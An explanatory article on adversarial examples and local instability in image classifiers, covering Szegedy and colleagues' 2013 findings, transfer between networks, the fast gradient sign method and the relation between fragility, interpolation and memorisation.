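# Adversarial examples and local instability in neural networks that fit their data

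## What does it mean for a model to be unstable near an input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer is the same as before. In the usual case, a program shifts a picture's pixel values by amounts too small to see, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it a different label. The term dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a paper on image classifiers, some of which made no errors on their training data.

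Such failures are a puzzle about learning, because the same network may label nearly every new picture correctly. When a model answers a question correctly but fails on a slightly altered version, researchers often take the failure as a sign that the model had memorised the original. Whether they are right depends on what "slightly", "fails" and "memorised" mean, and "memorised" has at least four meanings in current use.

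### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels and is stored as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier *f* for MNIST assigns one of the ten digits to any such list. The length of the list, here 784, is the input dimension *d*.

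A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the input and on *p* adjustable numbers, the network's parameters. The loss on an example is a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score, and training changes the parameters to lower the average loss over *n* labelled examples. Most adversarial examples are found by holding the parameters fixed and searching for a change to the input that raises the loss.

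Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every mango is a point in a square, and a classifier divides the square into a region labelled "good" and a region labelled "not good". The decision boundary is the line where the regions meet. For a digit image, the boundary is a surface in 784 dimensions, which can't be drawn, but it is still the set of points where the label changes.

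How close an input lies to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure distance. The change to an image, *r*, is also a list of 784 numbers. Its Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and its maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. If every pixel gets brighter by 0.01, the maximum norm of the change is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If a single pixel gets brighter by 0.28, the Euclidean norm is again 0.28, but the maximum norm is 28 times as large as for the uniform change. The single brighter pixel may well be noticeable, while the uniform change is nearly invisible. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

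The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. A model is locally stable at an input *x* if its prediction stays the same everywhere within distance ε of *x*; otherwise it is unstable, or fragile, there. The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to *x* that alters the prediction, so a model is stable at *x* whenever that distance exceeds ε. Before 2013, researchers tacitly assumed that neural networks were stable in this sense near training examples, as Szegedy and colleagues noted.

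### Test error and adversarial error

Let (*x*, *y*) be a fresh input with its correct label, drawn from the same source as the training data. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, define two error rates for a classifier *f*. In the notation used here, they are

$$\text{test error} = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial error} = \Pr\big[\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(z) \neq y\big]$$

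Test error is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that have at least one wrongly classified point within the budget. Since *x* is within distance ε of itself, adversarial error cannot be lower than test error. Adversarial error also depends on both stability and correctness, so a classifier that returns "seven" for every image is perfectly stable, yet both its errors are around 90%. The formula makes sense only if the correct answer is constant within the budget. If a good mango and a bad one lie closer together than ε, no classifier can avoid adversarial error on them.

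Test error can be close to zero while adversarial error is 100%. In a simple example, the inputs are the points on a metre rule, and the correct label is always "plus". A classifier returns "plus" everywhere except in 100 slivers, one in the middle of each centimetre and each a hundredth of a millimetre wide, where it returns "minus". The slivers add up to one millimetre out of a thousand, so the test error is 0.1%. With a budget of one millimetre, every point within a millimetre of a sliver is vulnerable. That is about two millimetres in every ten, so adversarial error is about 20%. With a budget of five millimetres, every point is within reach of a sliver, and adversarial error is 100%. It would still be 100% if the slivers were ten times thinner, though test error would fall to 0.01%.

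### What zero training error settles

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, so that training error is zero. A model *f* interpolates *n* training points if *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that infinitely many functions meet these conditions. They include absurd ones, such as a lookup table that returns the right label at each training point and a wrong label everywhere else.

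Trained networks with zero training error do not all fall at the good end of this range either. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one network design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels. Training accuracy was 100% both times. On test images, the network trained on true labels was right 86% of the time, and the network trained on random labels was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

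A network's scores vary continuously, so a correct prediction at a training point also holds for some distance around it, but that distance may be small. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the correct label's score is ahead of every other score by at least *m* at the point *x*, and each of those leads, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant at most *L*. Then no change smaller than *m*/*L* can overturn the prediction. Interpolation ensures that *m* is above zero at each correctly labelled training point, but it does not limit how large *L* can be, so it does not guarantee any minimum distance over which the prediction is stable.

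In *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021) worked out a case in which ordinary fitting produces something very like the rule with slivers. Inputs are points on the line from −1 to 1, and the *n* training points are equally spaced, 2/*n* apart. The correct label is +1 everywhere, so a constant function would fit perfectly. Their model is a weighted sum of a constant and far more sine and cosine waves than there are training points, and its prediction is the sign of the sum. Some of the cosine waves complete a whole number of cycles between one training point and the next. These waves equal 1 at every training point, as the constant does, so they fit the labels equally well. The fitting rule picks the exact fit with the smallest (weighted) coefficients, and that fit combines the constant with all of these waves. At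 the training points the waves peak together and the sum is 1. Elsewhere they largely cancel, so the curve stays just above zero except for narrow dips below zero right beside the training points.

As *n* grows, test error in this model goes to zero, while adversarial error for a budget on the order of 1/*n* goes to one, even though every label in the data is correct. This is a toy example, and the budget is about as large as the spacing between training points. For much smaller budgets, on the order of one over the number of waves, adversarial error also goes to zero. If the fitting rule favours the constant strongly enough, the dips disappear and both test and adversarial error go to zero, with the training labels still fitted exactly. Here, the rule for choosing among exact fits determines whether the solution is fragile or stable.

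Real training sets contain wrong labels, and Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Label noise at rate η means that a share η of the training examples are mislabelled. Theorists, including Sanyal and colleagues, often model it by flipping each label independently with probability η. With 60,000 training examples and η at 1%, an interpolating model must give the wrong answer at about 600 points. This need not raise test error much, because a classifier could in principle be wrong at those points and right everywhere else. Interpolating noisy labels is usually called benign overfitting when it does little or no harm to test error, whatever its other effects. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies harm.

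### Four things called memorisation

A model that fits a mislabelled example cannot have inferred that label from the rest of the data, so it is natural to say that the model memorised the label. Researchers also use "memorised" far more widely.

In its loosest sense, memorisation means fitting the training data exactly, which is also called interpolation. Anyone who has the data can easily check this by running the model on it and counting the errors.

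Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a stricter definition, which compares training with an example to training without it. For a training procedure *A*, a dataset *S* and its *i*-th example (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

where *h* is the model that comes out of training, *S* with the superscript "∖*i*" is the dataset with example *i* removed, and the probabilities run over the randomness in training, such as the random starting parameters. For a neatly written 1, both terms are close to one and the score is close to zero, because the other 1s in the data are enough. For a 1 with the label "7", a network that interpolates gets the recorded label "right" only if the example was in the training set, and the score is close to one. Feldman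 suggests calling a label memorised when the score passes some fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

A network can fit every training example and still have a low average memorization score. Feldman notes that the average score, in expectation over datasets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, so a network with no training error and a test error of 2% has an average score of only about 0.02. The score also depends on the training procedure and the dataset, so inspecting a single trained model cannot reveal it, and estimating it requires training many networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that the direct method would need millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, using a random 70% of the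 data for each network. They then compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more, while high scores were much rarer on MNIST. For language models, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this comparison for a whole passage of text.

An example is a training member if it was in the training set, whatever its score, so the neat 1 and the mislabelled one are both members. When the members are questions from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, this is called contamination. Investigators can check membership in the training records if these exist. Otherwise, they use membership inference, which *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) describes as an attack that tries to determine, given a model and a data point, whether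 the point was in the training data. With text there is also extraction, in which a model reproduces a training passage word for word.

Finally, people who test language models often use "memorisation" to mean that a model answers a question correctly because it has seen it, and has no method that works on similar questions. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, compare such a model to a student who can repeat the problems prepared for an exam but fails once a problem changes a little. Training records and memorisation scores can't establish this kind of memorisation, because a model may have seen a question, and even needed to see it to answer correctly, yet have learned the method from it. The evidence has to come from other questions that call for the same method.

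### The inference from fragility to memorisation

In *Learned or Memorized?*, a study of eight code-writing language models, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) state the inference explicitly as the "Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis". It predicts that a model that has memorised some content will do much worse when the input changes slightly, while a model that has learned the underlying pattern will do about as well or decline gradually. (They call the second kind of model "interpolating", which is close to the reverse of the usage above.) To test a model, they make small changes of increasing strength to a prompt and record the largest drop in performance between one level and the next. They treat unusually large drops across a benchmark as a sign of possible contamination or memorisation.

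In outline, the argument is that a model memorised an input if it gets that input right but fails when the input is slightly changed. Researchers draw different conclusions from it. Much of Djiré and colleagues' interest is in whether benchmarks leaked into the training data. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on known puzzles, so they already knew the puzzles were in the training data. They took failure on altered puzzles as evidence that the models were recalling answers without having a method for solving the puzzles.

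The changes differ as well. Djiré and colleagues make only edits that would not alter a person's response, in keeping with the definition of an adversarial example. Xie and colleagues reword some puzzles, but they also replace single statements so that the puzzle has a new solution, and a model can then be wrong because it repeats its old answer. Djiré and colleagues also give an alternative cause of high sensitivity, which they call knowledge gaps. The model may have had too little exposure to the principles that the altered problems require.

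## What did Szegedy and his co-authors find in 2013?

### The assumption they tested

People who read fragility as a sign of memorisation expect a model that has learned something general to be stable close to the examples it has seen. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a common argument for deep networks relied on the same expectation. Two photographs of one object from different viewpoints can differ in almost every pixel, yet a good network may label both correctly, even if it saw nothing close to one of them in training. Researchers credited this ability to the network's many layers. They assumed that the network would also give the correct label a high probability for every image within some small radius of a training image. This seems a safe assumption for photographs, since a change too faint to see does not normally turn one kind of object into another.

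The group found the failure while studying which characteristics of an image a network had learned to use, according to *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning (Biggio and Roli, 2017). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. They expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper in December 2013 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2014, so other papers give it either date. The paper was the runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award (ICLR, 2024).

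### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

By 2013, researchers had spent about a decade studying how people fool classifiers on purpose. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that most data-mining methods assume the data source does not react to the classifier, whereas spammers and fraudsters adapt to it. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two such filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and padded spam with words typical of legitimate email. With at most 150 added words, half of the previously blocked spam got through. If the spammer could first send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough.

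Those filters are linear, meaning that their decision boundary is flat, and some researchers hoped that classifiers with curved boundaries would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the strongest attack its designers could think of got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear classifier, but that attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, instead used the gradient of the classifier's own score, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input lowers that score fastest. Their attack could only add keywords to a PDF file, because removing content tends to break the file. A linear classifier missed nearly every malicious file after five to ten additions. Neural networks were harder to fool at first, because their scores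 were so flat around most malicious files that the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. They failed too once the attack included a term that pulled each file towards legitimate ones. Attacks prepared on a substitute classifier, trained on only 100 files, worked almost as well as attacks on the real one.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Biggio's group and Szegedy's group with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio and colleagues limited how much an input could change and looked for one that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence, because a real attacker would want the same. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. The size of that change is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, so their method also measures local stability.

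### How the search works

Let *x* be an image whose *d* pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and let ℓ be any label other than the one that the network *f* gives it. The aim is to find the change *r* that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = \ell \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

The first condition demands the chosen label, and the second keeps every pixel within the legal range. The exact problem is hard. One difficulty is that the label jumps from one value to another at the boundary, so a program that sees only the label gets no hint about which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the first condition with a penalty, the network's loss for the label ℓ, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour ℓ:

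$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, \ell) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

The constant *c* sets the price of distance. If *c* is large, the cheapest solution leaves the image almost alone and the label stays the same. If *c* is small, the image moves as far as it must. A search over *c* then finds the value at which the label only just switches. (The paper asks for the smallest *c* that produces ℓ. Since *c* multiplies the size of the change, however, the smallest change goes with the largest *c* that still works.)

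For each value of *c*, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses a function's slope and an estimate of its curvature built up from recent steps. The box constraint keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

This procedure would find the smallest change if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not, so the search can settle on a larger change than necessary. The distances in the paper are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the nearest boundary. They still support the claim that networks are fragile, but they are less reliable for comparing two networks, since one may look more stable only because the search did worse on it.

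### Training images, test images and noise

Most of the measurements use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues report the size of a change to an image as its distortion, the square root of the average squared change per pixel. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the Euclidean norm of a change is 28 times its distortion. The table gives their results for six classifiers. "100-100-10" means a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs, one per digit. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

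| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Average distortion that brings training accuracy to 0% | Error on training images with Gaussian noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| 100-100-10 network | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
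| 200-200-10 network | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
| Autoencoder with linear classifier | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

The 100-100-10 network fitted every training label, but the search found a wrongly classified version of every training image, at an average distortion of 0.058, or about 1.6 in Euclidean norm. A test with random noise would have made this network look very stable. Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, caused no errors at a distortion of 0.1, almost twice as large. At 0.3, the error rate was 5%. Even at 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, Szegedy and his co-authors report 51% accuracy.

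None of the linear classifiers fit the MNIST training data exactly, and the one with the weakest weight decay misclassified 6.7% of its training images. It failed at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the two networks with no training error. A model can therefore be this fragile without reaching zero training error. Stronger weight decay raised the average distortion to 0.14, but the classifier then misclassified a fifth of all digits.

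On MNIST, a distortion of 0.058 is about 15 steps on a scale of 255 grey levels, which is enough to show on a plain background but leaves the digit easy to read. The changes to photographs were invisible. For AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying ImageNet photographs, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in one set of examples an ostrich, and the researchers say they picked that set strictly at random. They also tested a network with about a billion parameters that had trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. A car detector built on its output stopped recognising cars after similar changes. The researchers report that the search succeeded for every image on every network they studied.

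The MNIST images discussed so far were ones the networks had trained on. If training on an image made a network's answer there unusually fragile or unusually secure, test images should lie at a different distance from the boundary. A second experiment allows a rough comparison. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained three networks on one half each, and ran the search on test images. Each network had no errors on its own half and about 2% errors on the test set. The average distortions were 0.062, 0.059 and 0.058, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the training images of the two interpolating networks above. A modest difference could have gone unnoticed, because these networks trained on only half as much data and the paper gives no figures for training and test images on the same network. Still, there is no sign in the results that training images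 are more fragile than new ones.

The researchers also trained a 100-100-10 network while continually mixing fresh adversarial examples into its training data, and its error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%. Weight decay alone gave 1.6% for a network of that size, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave about 1.3%. The gain appeared only when they also made adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs and used them to train the layers above. They did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

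### Do the same changes fool other networks?

Repeated training runs give different parameters, so the exact change that fools one network might not fool another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by feeding adversarial examples made for one model to other models and counting the errors. An adversarial example that also fools another model is said to transfer.

Adversarial examples transferred modestly between the two interpolating networks in the table. Changes made for the 100-100-10 network caused 6.6% errors on the 200-200-10 network, and changes made for the 200-200-10 network caused 20.3% errors on the 100-100-10 network, while noise of 0.1 caused none. Some other error rates in the table are not evidence of transfer. For example, the linear classifier with very strong weight decay got 21.1% of the 100-100-10 network's adversarial examples wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered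 training images wrong.

These models had all trained on the same images, so they might have picked up the same peculiarities of that sample. Splitting the training data into two halves, A and B, removes this overlap. Each cell in the next table gives a network's error on altered test images, first with the smallest changes the search found and then with those changes enlarged by about two thirds, to a distortion of 0.1.

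| Changes made for | Error of 100-100-10, half A | Error of 123-456-10, half A | Error of 100-100-10, half B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, half A | 100%, then 100% | 26.2%, then 98% | 5.9%, then 43% |
| 123-456-10, half A | 6.25%, then 96% | 100%, then 100% | 5.1%, then 22% |
| 100-100-10, half B | 8.2%, then 27% | 8.2%, then 50% | 100%, then 100% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06, then 0.1 | 2.2%, then 2.6% | 2.6%, then 2.8% | 2.4%, then 2.7% |

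The smallest changes that fooled the 100-100-10 network trained on half A caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained only on half B, not far above that network's 2.1% on unaltered test images. The enlarged changes caused 43% errors, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. The 5.9% figure is low partly because the method stops each smallest change just past the boundary of the network it was made for, so the change fails against any network whose boundary lies slightly further out.

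Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal" and not just a result of overfitting to one model or one choice of training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why. If a network errs near an image because it overfitted its particular training examples, a second network trained on different examples should err near different images. Overfitting would not explain why both networks often misclassify the same altered image and give it the same wrong label.

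This counts strongly against the idea that the failures depend wholly on which images a network happened to fit. But another comparison in the table suggests that a large part of what these adversarial examples exploit was specific to the training sample. The enlarged changes made for the 123-456-10 network caused 96% errors on a 100-100-10 network trained on the same half, and 22% on one trained on the other half. The two target networks have the same design, so the gap comes from the training data, perhaps along with chance differences between runs.

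Transfer also does not rule out exact fitting as a cause, because all three networks in the experiment interpolated their training data. The same table could result if interpolation generally led to fragility, and did so in similar directions whenever the data came from the same source. The linear classifiers are evidence against this, since they were just as fragile without interpolating. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in slides for a reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), that the networks were not overfitting in any obvious sense, since they did well on new images from the same source.

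Later studies also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues divided MNIST into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images and trained models of five types on each, including neural networks and decision trees. Adversarial examples transferred at non-negligible rates between models of every type, with rates above 94% for logistic regression, a linear method. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that changes to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images fooled other networks of the same design about as often as they fooled the original network, or slightly less often. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), transfer was much stronger within one family of networks than to networks with a different architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*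 (2026) links transfer to shared architecture, pretraining and training data, and which of these matters most depends on the attack. Researchers have proposed several explanations for transfer, including that networks learn the same real but faint patterns in the data.

### What the Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet can and cannot show

Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input, to find out where the instability might arise. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a constant doesn't change the difference between two inputs, and replacing negative numbers with zero can't increase it. The layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, is therefore at most the operator norm of the matrix, the largest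 factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, also can't increase a difference. For layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image, the researchers used the Fourier transform to derive a formula for the operator norm.

A change that passes through several layers can grow by at most the product of their constants. For AlexNet, the upper bounds on these constants were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation layers. If the correct label's score were 10 higher than every other score, a constant that large would guarantee a stable prediction only for changes up to a size of about 0.00001. That is far less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record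 in one pixel, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

A bound too large to be useful does not show that a network is fragile, because the network's true constant may be much smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Yet the two layers together leave the size of any change the same, because each shrinks the direction that the other stretches. The product matches the true constant only when the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most.

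Shalizi also objected that a Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like photographs, while the puzzle concerns what happens near real images. A large change in the scores may also leave the labels in the same order. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, but that large bounds do not automatically mean they exist. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and noted that the bounds were not meant to explain transfer. The altered photographs are the evidence that AlexNet is fragile, and the bounds show only that its weights don't rule such photographs out.

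### Rare errors close to every image

The paper ends with the puzzle of how a network can label new images so well and yet fail right beside almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, and yet be dense, like the rational numbers. The rational numbers (the fractions) take up no length on the number line, but there is one within any distance, however small, of every point. Errors arranged this way would have no effect on test error, but adversarial error would be 100% for any budget. The researchers added that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

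The comparison cannot hold literally for an ordinary network, because its scores are continuous and so every correctly labelled image has at least a small error-free region around it. In a looser version, errors can be rare and still lie within a small, fixed distance of nearly every image. The classifier on the metre rule, with its thin slivers of wrong answers, is an example.

Even the looser version doesn't specify what the regions of error look like. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "pockets" that random sampling would seldom hit. Their transfer experiment makes very small pockets unlikely, because changes enlarged by about two thirds still fooled, every time, the network they were made for. If the pockets were tiny and isolated, a longer step in the same direction would often have landed beyond them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on one MNIST image by moving it along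 a single harmful direction, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes in a well-chosen direction add up, and they rejected the comparison with the rational numbers. Random changes seldom point the right way, so even broad regions of error can be rare. A later theorem about mislabelled training examples gives conditions under which errors must lie close to a large share of all inputs.

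## Why do tiny chosen changes succeed where larger random noise fails?

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Suppose the classifier answers "3" when the score is positive and "7" when it is negative, and the budget lets every pixel change by at most ε. Changing pixel *i* by *rᵢ* moves the score by *wᵢrᵢ*, which is at most ε|*wᵢ*|. A pixel reaches that maximum when it changes by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and all the pixels can do so at once. The largest possible shift is therefore

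$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i r_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \quad \text{reached at } r = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$$

For an MNIST digit, *d* is 784. If every weight is +1 or −1 and ε is 0.1, the chosen change moves the score by 0.1 × 784 = 78.4. If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the change is the same size in both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm, but the pixels' effects on the score mostly cancel. The resulting shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The chosen change therefore moves the score √784 = 28 times as far as typical random noise of the same size.

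If a digit's score is 40, a chosen change of just over 0.05 per pixel will turn it negative. Random noise would need to be about 1.4 per pixel to have a typical effect of 40, but the whole range from black to white is only 1. A chosen change can have at most √*d* times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, and it reaches that limit when all the weights are about the same size. If the score depended on a single pixel, a random change of the same size would lower the score just as much half the time.

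A neural network's score is not linear in the pixels, but over a short distance its loss may be close to linear. The gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel, then plays the part of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore perturb an image by

$$r = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}_f(x, y)\big)$$

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search took many. It changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount rather than searching for the smallest harmful change. If it failed on an image, that would not prove the network stable around that image.

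In 2014 this one step defeated most of the networks the group tried. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, changed its classification of one image at ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

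These error rates are evidence that the networks were nearly linear over the distances involved, because a step based on the local slope would work less often if the slope changed quickly. The wrong labels are further evidence. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A network built from units that respond only near particular points agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. The researchers infer that networks trained on similar data all resemble the same linear classifier, which would also explain much of the transfer of adversarial examples between them.

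### What errors under noise reveal about the boundary

If the boundary near an image is flat, only the part of a change that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer to it. Random noise is spread over all *d* dimensions of the input, so only about 1/√*d* of its length lies in that direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a change in a random direction must be about √*d* times the distance to the boundary to alter the label, provided the boundary is not too curved.

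If an attacker can search only among combinations of *m* randomly chosen directions, the smallest harmful change is about √(*d*/*m*) times the distance to the boundary, where *d* is the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, this factor is 10 when *m* is 1% of *d*. For pure noise, it is nearly 400. A mostly random change with a small amount of choice in it can therefore be small enough to escape notice.

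Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran this argument in the other direction and used errors under noise to predict how close the boundary is. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The part of the noise that lies along the direction to a flat boundary is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation σ whatever the number of pixels. The noisy image crosses the boundary when this part exceeds the distance *D*. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, then

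$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma), \quad \text{or} \quad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives *D* = 0.23. In three dimensions the noise itself would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there the typical length is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, more than 20 times *D*. A model that gets 99% of such noisy copies right must still, if its boundary is flat, have an error 0.23 away.

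Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an iterative gradient method. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. The largest exception was a network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were further away than its noise results implied. On these networks, adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect given the errors under noise. Explaining them therefore doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary, but it does require explaining why the networks make errors under noise at all.

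### When random sampling misses the instability

Passing many random-noise tests is weak evidence that no error lies nearby. Suppose a model makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1. Its true error rate under that noise is then probably below 0.3%, which would put a flat boundary at least 0.27 away. Showing that the boundary is at least 0.5 away would take about 10 million copies without an error, and a distance of 1 would take about 4 × 10²³. If the boundary isn't flat, even that many copies wouldn't rule out a small region of error closer to the input.

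Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a paper from the group of the mathematician Desmond Higham and collaborators, made the problem precise. Let a flat boundary lie at distance *D* from an image, and draw random changes evenly from a ball of radius δ around it, with δ at least *D*. The chance that one draw alters the label is at most

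$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{D^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{d/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball five times as wide as the distance to the boundary, the chance that a random point in the ball lies across the boundary is less than one in 10²⁷. The researchers therefore distinguish deterministic stability, another name for local stability, from probabilistic stability, which requires only that a random change is very unlikely to alter the answer. They proved that, in a high-dimensional model of two overlapping classes, a classifier can be almost always right and almost always unaffected by random changes, yet have an adversarial example close to almost every input.

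They also tested trained networks. For three datasets, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart, and for ImageNet they used existing networks. They attacked each image along the gradient. When the attack succeeded, they also drew 2,000 random changes to that image. The table gives medians for a selection of class pairs, first for training images and then for test images.

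| Dataset | Images the attack could alter | Of these, altered by any random change up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9%, 90.0% | 0.02%, 0.17% | 2.65%, 2.57% | 41.2%, 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.6%, 53.0% | 0.07%, 0.09% | 10.7%, 13.4% | 56.8%, 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.5%, 77.0% | 0.36%, 0.36% | 5.8%, 5.1% | 39.3%, 36.1% |
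| ImageNet (ResNet50, test only) | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

Random changes twice as large as the successful attack almost never worked, even in 2,000 attempts. The results were nearly the same for training and test images, so fitting an image did not noticeably change how fragile the network was around it.

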